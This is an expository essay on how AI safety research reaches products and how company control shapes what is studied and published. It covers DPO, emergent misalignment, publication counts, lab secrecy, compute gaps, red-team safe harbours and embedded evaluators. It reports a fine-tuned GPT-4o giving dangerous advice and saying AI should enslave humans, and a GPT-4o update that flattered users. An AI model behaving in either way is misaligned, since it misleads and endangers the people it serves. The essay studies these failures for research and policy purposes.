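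The Stanford group could improve on RLHF partly because companies had published both the method and the data. The human judgments of Reddit summaries came from OpenAI's earlier research, and Anthropic had released the 170,000 conversations that the group used to test DPO on dialogue.

The improvement then went back to a company. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's 2024 paper on its open-weight models, reports that Meta trained them with DPO. Meta also tried methods such as PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. The paper came out 14 months after the Stanford paper, and the largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters, nearly 70 times as many as the largest model Rafailov and colleagues had tested.

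Meta's engineers changed the method's calculation to ignore formatting markers, such as the one that ends an answer, because this made training more stable. They also kept collecting new preferences on answers from their best recent models. A company whose staff had never trained a model on preferences would probably have struggled to find the problems these changes addressed, let alone fix them.

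Llama 3 is unusually good evidence because Meta published how it trained the model. When a company keeps its methods secret, outsiders can't confirm whether it uses DPO.

### Emergent misalignment

Companies can adopt methods such as RLHF and DPO. Much safety research instead identifies problems, and it is harder to see what happens to those findings.

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues, who worked mainly at nonprofits and universities, reported that they had used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on examples of code with security holes that users weren't told about. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. For example, it sometimes gave dangerous advice or said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe it as narrow training that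 makes a model misaligned broadly but unevenly, so that it behaves much worse on some questions than on others.

OpenAI published a follow-up in June 2025. Its researchers had access to the internals of GPT-4o, which Betley's group lacked, and they found internal patterns that resembled a badly behaved character. The model behaved worse when they strengthened the most important pattern and better when they weakened it. A few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to largely repair the model.

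Outsiders used paid access to an OpenAI model to find a failure, and OpenAI's researchers explained part of it within about four months. This was much faster than either of the other histories, but it ended with a paper. OpenAI didn't announce a changed product like the one it had announced with InstructGPT.

The finding may still have affected products without customers noticing, by helping companies prevent the problem. A company that knows about emergent misalignment can throw out a suspicious set of training examples, or test a newly trained model on subjects far from the ones it trained on. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity on a question, measured before the narrow training, could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. A company might use this to decide which questions to test most carefully.

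### What makes a finding easy to use

Whether a method reaches products depends heavily on how much computing it takes and how much ability the model loses. RLHF added less than 2% to the computing used to train GPT-3, and DPO further reduced the computing needed to train on preferences. Ouyang and colleagues call the loss of ability an "alignment tax", and warn that companies may not adopt a technique if the tax is high. Their first version of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of language ability, but they recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last step of training.

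Findings are also more likely to reach products when the gain is easy to measure. OpenAI could show that people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and Meta could compare DPO and PPO directly. A team that spends a month checking a loan model for bias may delay the product without having a measurable gain to show its manager. In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support only after customers asked for it. Regulation can have the same effect, because a manager who doubts the value of a fairness test will still want to obey the law.

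Free code matters less to adoption than academics might hope. Rafailov and colleagues printed the few lines of code for DPO's central calculation in their paper, which must have encouraged people to try it. But fairness toolkits were also free, and for years hardly anybody in the early studies used them. Staff knowledge probably explains the difference. Engineers who already trained models on human preferences could quickly understand DPO and see what it would save them, whereas many people who opened a fairness toolkit didn't know which of its measures applied to their product.

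These examples reflect a strong selection effect. RLHF and DPO are famous because companies used them, and nobody documents equally good methods that every company ignored. The toolkits partly correct for this because their slow spread is documented, but they can't be used to estimate how many useful safety findings never reach a product.

The histories don't clearly favour either joint teams or separate laboratories. RLHF took more than four years to become part of a product, even though OpenAI did most of the work itself. DPO came from a university and was in a major company's models in little over a year, but it improved something companies were already doing, which is easier. An academic who wants a company to adopt a safety method would do well to build on existing practice in the same way. She could compare her method with the one the company's engineers use now, report any loss in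 ordinary performance, and test it on the largest open-weight model she can afford to run.

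## How company control affects which safety questions are studied and published

Academics who build on companies' methods tend to work on problems that companies already care about. This matters because companies have reasons not to study every important problem or publish everything they find. A company can affect what the public learns about AI safety by choosing its researchers' questions, withholding some of their results, or slanting the conclusions it publishes. Anyone can get some idea of the questions a company chooses by counting its published papers. Withheld results usually become public only when staff talk to reporters, and a slanted conclusion may go unnoticed until somebody repeats the work.

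### Counting papers from companies and universities

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Strauss and colleagues classed 1,178 of the papers as research on safety or reliability. The peer-reviewed version (2026) reports the same two totals and much the same conclusions. The more detailed figures come from the 2025 version.

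Many AI papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues used fractional authorship, which divides credit according to each institution's share of the authors. If a paper with 200 citations has two authors at OpenAI and two at Stanford, each institution gets 0.5 papers and 100 citations. A company can't get full credit for a paper that one employee joined, but the method also gives a student who ran every experiment the same weight as a manager who read a draft.

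| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

Google DeepMind had 69,453 citations, more than the four most-cited universities combined. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. The questions companies choose therefore probably influence what everybody else studies.

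A single missing paper can change the citation totals substantially, though. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to lack OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, whose citations, about 13,000, would have raised OpenAI's total by 73%.

Companies also devoted a larger share of their published papers to safety and reliability than universities did. Companies published 255 such papers out of 1,527, or nearly 17% (Strauss and colleagues give 16%), while universities published 438 out of 3,578, or 12%. These figures exclude unpublished research. If the five companies had written about 560 more papers on other subjects and kept them private, their true share would also be 12%. That is quite possible, since companies are reluctant to reveal how they make their models more capable.

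Companies' safety research concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release, while universities paid much more attention to ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues worry that this leaves too little research on AI systems that people are already using.

### Research on high-risk uses

To measure this neglect, Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words connected with eight risky uses or problems. They found 67 company papers, or 4.4% of the companies' total, and 217 university papers, or 6.1%. They conclude that companies "severely neglect" these risks, but universities largely neglected them too. At the universities' rate, the five companies would have published about 93 such papers over more than five years, instead of 67.

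The figures for each area are more informative than the totals. The table gives the number of papers in each area and, in brackets, the number per 1,000 generative AI papers.

| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (14.8) | 9 (5.9) |
| Misinformation | 53 (14.8) | 8 (5.2) |
| Finance | 36 (10.1) | 9 (5.9) |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 28 (7.8) | 24 (15.7) |
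| Influence on users, including flattery and addiction | 16 (4.5) | 6 (3.9) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (4.5) | 5 (3.3) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (4.2) | 7 (4.6) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.8) | 2 (1.3) |

Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities did. Most of the universities' overall lead comes from medicine and misinformation. Without those two areas, the companies' share is slightly higher, at about 3.5% compared with 3.2% for universities.

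The gap in medicine may have little to do with profit, since Stanford, New York University and the University of Washington have medical schools whose staff write about hospitals. Differences in expertise don't explain the gap in misinformation as easily, because Meta and Google have plenty of relevant expertise and run some of the world's largest platforms on which it spreads. Commercial incentives could explain why there are few papers on misinformation and many on accuracy. Customers complain about wrong facts and broken code, but people misled by a fake news story may never have used the model that wrote it. The evidence is weak, because there are only eight papers on misinformation and a few more would change the comparison.

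Neither the academics nor the companies had any papers on addiction to chatbots or on the relationships people form with them. Families were already suing Character.AI, a company that offers AI companions, alleging that its chatbots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

### How much company incentives can explain

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have good financial reasons not to publish what their records of product use reveal. A log of conversations might show bias or manipulation and be used as evidence in a lawsuit. University researchers don't face this risk, but they lack access to the logs, so both groups could neglect research on deployed products.

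This makes universities a poor guide to what companies would study without commercial pressure, so comparing the two groups can't settle how much of the neglect is commercial. Companies have the logs, and if they didn't fear lawsuits, they might devote far more than 6.1% of their papers to these risks. Incentives might therefore explain much more than the difference of 26 papers, or they might explain less if medical schools account for much of that difference.

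People's beliefs about AI also affect what they study. Strauss and colleagues argue that worry about human extinction has drawn research towards what a model might do by itself and away from ordinary products. A researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone has reason to study deception before advertising, even if nobody pays her to. To separate the effect of such beliefs from the profit motive, one could compare Anthropic and OpenAI, whose founders had these worries, with Microsoft and Meta, which began as ordinary technology companies. But Strauss and colleagues combined the five companies they studied when they counted papers on high-risk uses.

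The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary by the same team, uses OpenAI's spring 2025 update to GPT-4o as an example of the neglect. Users complained that the model had become absurdly flattering, and OpenAI admitted that its release process had no tests for sycophancy. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thought the flattery was an honest technical mistake, because OpenAI's culture favours useful answers over keeping people hooked. Strauss and colleagues replied that competition still explained why OpenAI had released the update so quickly despite conflicting test results.

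The episode is a better example of a company failing to use its research in time than of one avoiding a question. OpenAI said its researchers were already studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that this work wasn't yet part of the release process.

### What the counts leave out

A keyword search can miss relevant papers and include irrelevant ones. The keywords for medicine are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search could miss a study of a chatbot that gives patients bad advice. For finance, any abstract with the word "financial" would count, including one about a model that predicts share prices. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the financial ones also counted as safety research. The true number of papers about harm in these areas could be smaller than the table shows.

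The team also overstates the result in its summary, claiming that 96% of companies' safety research stops before a product reaches the market. But the 96% is the share of all generative AI papers that didn't match the keywords, and most of those papers aren't about safety. The full study suggests that 15% to 35% of papers on testing and evaluation deal seriously with deployed systems.

To identify safety papers, Strauss and colleagues first searched for words such as "risk", "bias" and "evaluation", which cut the collection by about half. They then used an OpenAI language model to screen the rest, and it rejected around two-thirds. The model also assigned each safety paper to a single category, using only the title and abstract. It put several papers on sycophancy under alignment instead of the category for risks in deployed products. Strauss and colleagues don't report how often the model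 agreed with human readers, although Ahmed, Das and colleagues did report this for their classification of papers on responsible AI.

The main database had no Anthropic papers. Strauss and colleagues took Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' websites, including blog posts, but didn't do the same for Meta. The six universities are also among the best funded in the world. Less wealthy universities might publish more on how people use AI because such studies can be cheap, or they might publish less because they have fewer medical schools and industry contacts.

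### Which technical questions companies chose

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked more closely at technical work on large-scale accidents and misuse. They found 80 papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by hand into topics. They also considered how each topic might affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products.

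| Topic | Papers | What the company might gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Chatbots become more helpful and less offensive |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out what a model computes) | 19 | Impresses potential recruits, but might encourage regulation |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Opens up high-stakes markets, but papers may help attackers |
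| Tests for dangerous abilities or aims | 9 | Helps satisfy regulators, but failing a test looks bad |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Fixes could make agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | More dependable products, though some methods are very theoretical |
| Safer alternatives to current AI designs | 2 | Any benefit is far off |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Helps with privacy law and safety rules |
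| Model organisms (models trained to misbehave for study) | 1 | Might alarm the public and create legal liability |
| Safety of several AI systems together | 0 | Useful for agents, but blame for failures is unclear |
| Control (preventing harm from a model that may be misaligned) | 0 | Allows riskier models to be used, but sounds alarming |

Commercial incentives explain well why companies published more on human feedback than on anything else, since it made chatbots much more popular with users. They explain the interpretability research less well, because its commercial benefits are indirect and most customers never see it. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may be the reason. Commercial incentives also don't explain well why the three companies had published only three papers on honesty, since more honest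 models would be extremely valuable. Researchers' own beliefs and how promising a method looked must also have mattered.

The liability problem with model organisms is particularly worrying. A company usually ignores a topic because it expects to gain nothing from it, but here learning the answer could hurt the company. If its researchers have shown that its models can learn to deceive people, the company will find it harder to tell a court that it couldn't have known. This gives companies an incentive to avoid the research, though Delaney and colleagues don't show that any company has done so on legal advice.

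Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would continue to do little research on model organisms, interactions between several AI systems, and safer alternatives to current designs. The first prediction now looks too pessimistic. OpenAI's 2025 study of emergent misalignment, for example, was model organism research. Their count of zero papers on interactions between several AI systems was already misleading in 2024. DeepMind had published work on cooperation between AI systems, but their search missed it, in some cases because the title lacked their keywords or the first author worked elsewhere.

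### How much of each company's output is about safety

Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) is a simpler and more recent count. Finke gathered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, running up to the end of 2025. He gave each title to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated the probability that the work was about safety. He then fitted a curve for each company to show how safety's share of the research had changed. The share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling clearly at Anthropic.

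Finke's count missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where much of the company's safety work appears, so the result is weak evidence against Anthropic's reputation as the most safety-minded of the three. A reader pointed out the omission when Finke posted the count on a discussion site, and Finke agreed that he should add the blog. Another reader noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its language models, which lowers the share of its output that is about safety. Finke warned that a blog post and a paper aren't equivalent, and he doubted that his measurement reflects real commitment to safety.

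A deeper objection is that frontier companies rarely publish research on making language models more capable. Suppose a company finishes 100 projects in a year, 20 of them on safety. If it publishes everything, safety makes up 20% of its published projects. If it publishes all the safety work but only 20 of the other 80 projects, the share is 50%, even though the company has done no more safety research. A rising share could therefore just mean that a company is publishing less of its other research. To measure how much effort goes into safety, companies would have to disclose how many people and processors they assign to it.

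### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the report's description of a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication, and one said they couldn't imagine the company releasing the Transformer papers now.

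The allegation that Google DeepMind held back papers because of their findings is more serious for safety research than its six-month embargo on strategic papers, which is mainly commercial and not very long. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company had held back work in which Google's models performed poorly, as well as work on the weaknesses of OpenAI's models. Publishing the work on OpenAI's models could have helped Google look better than its rival, so the company may also have wanted to avoid a public fight.

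Withholding results can mislead people even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose a company runs 20 fair comparisons between its model and a competitor's, and each model wins ten. If the company withholds five of its model's losses, readers will see ten wins and five losses. They will conclude that the company's model wins two-thirds of the time, and checking the 15 published comparisons will not reveal the mistake.

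DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. Somebody close to the company also told the *Financial Times* that it didn't block papers on security weaknesses, and that it routinely published them after giving developers a chance to fix the flaws. This contradicts part of what the scientists said, and outsiders can't check without seeing the rejected papers. But the scientists had first-hand experience of the process and the company didn't deny changing its rules, which is much more direct evidence than any count of publications. Finke's second-hand account slightly supports the scientists, since safety researchers he knew at DeepMind seemed to have more trouble getting permission to publish.

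The publication counts add little evidence that companies withhold research. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's generative AI papers between 2023 and 2024 and mention deliberate withholding as a possible cause. But papers also fell noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no policy of withholding them. Some of the decline may come from how the database collects recent papers.

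Stricter publication rules may also have led some researchers to leave Google. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff. Google DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. Staff also mentioned competitors' pay, low morale and the push to build products. A quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic and 14% went to OpenAI. Both companies also keep their most valuable methods secret, so the freedom to publish can't have been everyone's main reason for leaving.

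### Economic research at OpenAI

In December 2025, *Wired* reported a similar dispute about economists at OpenAI. Research on jobs is a good test of whether a company will publish findings that make people fear its product, though it isn't usually called safety research. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left in September after growing frustrated with limits on what he could publish. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". *Wired*'s sources said at least one other member of the team had left.

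*Wired* also obtained OpenAI's internal response. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that it shouldn't avoid hard subjects but, as a leading developer, should build solutions as well as point out problems. This is a sensible aim for a company, but it can easily become a reason to delay bad news. An economist might find that AI is eliminating entry-level jobs long before anybody has a good solution, and people choosing a degree would benefit from knowing straight away.

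Cunningham's complaint could mean that OpenAI published only the encouraging studies, or that managers pressed economists to interpret their results more positively. The evidence for withholding studies is stronger, because Cunningham was frustrated by limits on publishing certain kinds of work. An outsider would need to compare early drafts with the published papers to show that managers had changed the conclusions.

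### Contracts that forbid criticism

A company can also discourage people from discussing problems that never became papers. In November 2026, the *Washington Post* reported on non-disparagement clauses at Google DeepMind in London, which forbid staff to criticise the company. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that many employees had to sign such a clause to get the job. Dozens joined an internal discussion about the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. One anonymous employee said the public often learns about actual and potential harms only because staff speak out.

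Walker (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind faces protest over contracts that ban criticism for life* that Google says it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has changed new employees' contracts. Researchers want it to change the old agreements too. If Google doesn't intend to use the clauses, it would lose very little by removing them. It is unclear whether a court would enforce them, particularly against somebody reporting a danger to the public. But an employee who is unsure of the law may keep quiet to avoid the risk, as the staff who called the clauses intimidating recognised.

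These lifetime bans on criticism make it risky for former researchers to hint, even years later, that a company had known about a problem. A publication review can stop a paper but usually can't prevent such hints. The bans also make withheld research harder to detect, since nearly everything outsiders know about it comes from current and former staff.

### When withholding is reasonable

Some secrecy protects the public. Delaney and colleagues point out that research on robustness can teach attackers how to defeat a model's safeguards, and that some findings could help hostile governments. They also mention that writing a paper takes time and busy researchers may not bother, so an unpublished result hasn't necessarily been suppressed.

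A safety finding can often be published without its dangerous details. Suppose a researcher discovers a phrase that makes a chatbot explain how to produce a nerve agent. The company should keep the phrase secret, at least until it has fixed the problem and probably afterwards, since the phrase may work on other models. But it could announce that the weakness existed, how often the phrase worked and how long the fix took. Customers and regulators could use this information to judge the company's safeguards. A terrorist would learn almost nothing useful from it, so the danger of the phrase doesn't justify withholding all of it.

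Commercial secrecy is harder to judge when one method makes models both safer and more capable. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to work more on honesty because honest models are more useful, but warned that they might not publish the results for the same reason. A company that found an inexpensive way to stop its model from making things up would have a large advantage over competitors while it kept the method secret. Meanwhile, people using other models would continue to get false answers. The company would be protecting a legitimate investment, but its secrecy could harm the public much more than keeping a faster training method secret would.

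### Slanted conclusions

There is much less direct evidence that companies slant the conclusions of their safety research. None of these disputes includes a documented case of managers rewriting a safety finding. Companies also publish things that embarrass them. OpenAI reported that InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3, and later publicly explained how it had released a model that flattered users.

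Safety research can be slanted even if nobody rewrites a result. Delaney and colleagues argue that companies have an incentive to design safety tests that look rigorous but are fairly easy to pass. They add that outside firms may do the same if companies prefer to hire lenient testers. A researcher could then truthfully report a pass on a test that was a misleading choice. This argument is based on incentives, so it doesn't show that any particular test was too easy.

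Companies' descriptions of risks can also give a skewed view of them. Strauss and colleagues complain that companies' public reports on harm concentrate on malicious use, such as criminals using Claude for recruitment fraud and malware, and largely ignore harm that comes from pursuing profit. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing those cases, which it could have kept private. But a company can more easily write about criminals who abuse its product than about customers harmed when the product works as intended. Tobacco companies benefited from a similar imbalance in the research they funded.

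An outsider who suspects that a company's conclusion is slanted can look for choices that affected the result, such as which model the company used for comparison or when it stopped testing. If a paper reports that a new model flatters users less than its predecessor, it matters whether that predecessor was the version OpenAI had to withdraw. Other choices, such as a decision by staff not to report a test they ran, appear only in the company's own records.

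## What outside researchers can do without working at an AI company

Outside researchers can test AI companies' products and examine the inner workings of open-weight models, but most will never see a company's internal records. In 2026, a few began working inside AI companies without being employees. What outside researchers can learn depends on their computing power and on what companies let them see. Academics have far less computing power than companies do, but for much safety research the lack of access is the bigger problem.

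### The computing gap

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable AI models and counted a model as large if it was in the top quarter for computing among models of its time. Academic laboratories built about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities built one. Stanford HAI's list of notable models for 2025, which isn't limited to large ones, also has only one from academia alone.

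The gap is narrower in everyday research. Besiroglu and colleagues looked at the hardware described in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference. The hardware reported by industry groups was about five times as powerful as that of other groups, and around 30% of industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. But some industry teams had about the same resources as university teams.

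The computing used to train notable models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, whereas Moore's law, the usual rule of thumb for progress in chips, implies a doubling every two years. At these rates, the computing used for training grows about 1,000-fold in five years, while chips improve about sixfold. A university that spent the same amount on computers throughout would have fallen behind by a factor of about 180.

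Suppose a university group has a machine with eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip made for AI. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and training might reach 40% of that. In 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds, the machine does

8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.59 × 10⁶ ≈ 8 × 10²¹ operations.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The university's machine would need about 5,000 years to do that many, and the largest training runs of 2026 are probably bigger.

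Fine-tuning a small model is a completely different matter. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Fine-tuning an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens therefore takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁸ operations,

which the same machine can do in about 25 minutes. A month has room for 1,700 such runs, although testing the results and fixing mistakes would use up a lot of it.

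Memory can be a tighter limit than speed. Eight H100s together have 640 gigabytes. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 gigabytes to run and perhaps 130 to fine-tune in full, so it fits easily. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and needs about 810 gigabytes to load at ordinary precision. A group with eight H100s would have to compress it or find a second machine, and fine-tuning it in full would take far more memory. Large machines also need specialist engineers, whom few university groups employ.

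A university group can do thorough work on small models and some work on large open ones. It can't build a frontier model, but most safety questions don't require one. The harder problem is that if some failures appear only in the most capable models, as Anthropic has long argued, no number of runs on a small model will reveal them.

### What each kind of access allows

| Kind of access | What researchers can study | What stays out of reach | Who can withdraw it |
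|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | A model's internal workings, and how further training changes it | Private frontier models | Nobody, once they have a copy |
| Ordinary paid use | How current products behave | Internal workings and unreleased models | The company |
| Fine-tuning through a company's service | How new training changes a private model's behaviour | What changed inside the model | The company |
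| Public computing programmes | Larger open models, and new models trained from scratch | Private models, and training at frontier scale | The government that pays for them |
| Usage data | What happens to real users | Usually, the cause inside the model | The company |
| Embedded assessment | Unreleased models, training records and internal tests | Anything outside the agreed scope | The company, subject to the contract |

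Open weights give outside researchers the most lasting kind of access. A company can stop releasing new models, but it can't take back a copy on a university's computer, so another group can repeat an experiment on the same model years later. Open models also influence what academics study. After Google released BERT, an early language model, the number of NeurIPS papers that studied it or its close relatives rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021, about 3% of the conference's papers. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that companies can use such releases to draw researchers towards topics that interest the companies.

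A paying customer can test newer models but learns less about each one. METR (2026) had somewhat better access than a customer when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release. METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. However, the tasks were too easy to show the limits of the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on earlier trends and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, and wrote that it would need more time, more tests and more information from the company to be more confident.

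Researchers who pay for access may also be testing a different system from the one the public uses. Most automated testing goes through an API, the connection that lets one program send questions to another. Strauss and colleagues point out that a model reached this way may lack many of the guardrails in the company's own app. A researcher who sends 10,000 questions through the API may therefore not learn how the chatbot treats lonely teenagers who use the app.

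Outside researchers can use a company's fine-tuning service to run experiments on a private model, which is how Betley's group found emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. But the company chooses which models to offer and can refuse training data that looks harmful, including data a safety researcher may need.

Public computing programmes give researchers time on large computers. Besiroglu and colleagues discuss the National AI Research Resource in the United States and Britain's AI Research Resource. They want such programmes to favour work that companies are likely to neglect, including scrutiny of large models and research on safety and security. These computers are large only by academic standards. Isambard-AI, the largest in the British programme, has 5,448 chips roughly comparable to the H100, and would take more than seven years to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations, even if nobody else used it.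 It could do far more good by running hundreds of medium-sized projects on open models.

### Protection for people who test in good faith

To check whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent, a researcher types much the same prompts as someone who wants to make one. Companies' terms of use generally forbid both uses, so the researcher risks losing her account and, in theory, being sued.

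In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that followed their rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend researchers' accounts for it. Companies could let a trusted outside body, such as a university, decide who counts as a researcher, or offer a fair appeal to people whose accounts they close.

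The second promise probably matters more in practice. Suing a professor would bring a company terrible publicity, but closing an account takes a moment and can end a project. American copyright law offers limited help. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the ban on bypassing digital locks, partly because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms.

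*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and another group of colleagues, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security holes, and a way to send one report to every company affected. The last proposal matters because a trick that works on one chatbot often works on others, and a researcher who tells only one company leaves the rest exposed.

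A safe harbour protects researchers who already have some access, but it doesn't oblige a company to keep an old model available or share anything new.

### Records of how people use AI

Strauss and colleagues list four things that only companies have: logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data used for fine-tuning and the results of internal tests. Outsiders must rely on public databases of AI incidents, chat records that are old or too heavily summarised, and their own tests. Even companies' published analyses have gaps. Anthropic's Clio, a tool for studying conversations while protecting users' privacy, covered users of the company's app but not business customers who reached Claude through the API.

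Strauss and colleagues want companies to give researchers structured access to these records through a standard interface. This is more practical than it used to be because companies already monitor their AI systems with commercial and open-source software. Access could come in tiers. Anyone might see, for example, how many conversations each month involved self-harm. Approved researchers could run their own tests on the logs without reading them, and a much smaller group could read conversations in a secure room, with names removed.

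Because people suing a company could also use these logs, Strauss and colleagues think companies would probably need a safe harbour from liability. It is hard to decide how much it should cover. If it covered only what researchers found through the programme, companies would have less reason to refuse access. But if it stopped injured users from relying on evidence they could otherwise have obtained, the public would lose a lot for the sake of the research.

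Researchers can also collect conversations themselves. To build the WildChat dataset, academics offered people free use of ChatGPT in return for permission to record what they typed, and gathered about a million conversations. If a particular failure never appeared in a million independent conversations, a university could conclude without a company's help that it happens less than once in about 330,000, with 95% confidence by the rule of three. But people who know they are being recorded may avoid the most private subjects, where a chatbot can often do the most harm.

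### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late. Companies use their models internally long before releasing them, so a model could do damage before any outside tester had seen it. Apollo gives the example of the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A tester who sees only the model can't tell whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use it, or what happens when a monitor raises an alarm.

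Until recently, outsiders who wanted to see unreleased models had to give the company a lot of control. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) printed extracts from its contracts with testers. Testers had to submit papers for written approval before publication, and OpenAI treated anything an unreleased model produced as confidential. OpenAI said it checked papers for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that it never made payment depend on the results.

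The same document gives an example of outside work that needs little computing. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them to be as dangerous as it could make them, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Few outsiders could have repeated such an expensive experiment. OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its method, changed the experiment in response to some of their suggestions, and published its reasons for rejecting others.

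Anthropic's older terms were similar. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an agreement that let Anthropic redact or block it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But if a company blocked a review, the public might never learn that it existed.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the private talks that followed, that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets to rivals. They also discussed having employees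 watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Restricting an evaluator to one company would make it hard for them to compare safety precautions across companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models. An evaluator who has worked with four companies may notice that one lacks a precaution the others take, which staff at a single company can't easily do.

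The arrangements announced in October and November differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad access for six METR staff | A separate, agreed project for each organisation |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions, and METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can redact confidential information, and at least Apollo and Transluce can explain the effect |
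| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish their own findings, but Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

#### METR at Anthropic

春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff can use Anthropic's tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they also have company equipment and a place to work. Boero (2026) confirms in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto their conclusions.

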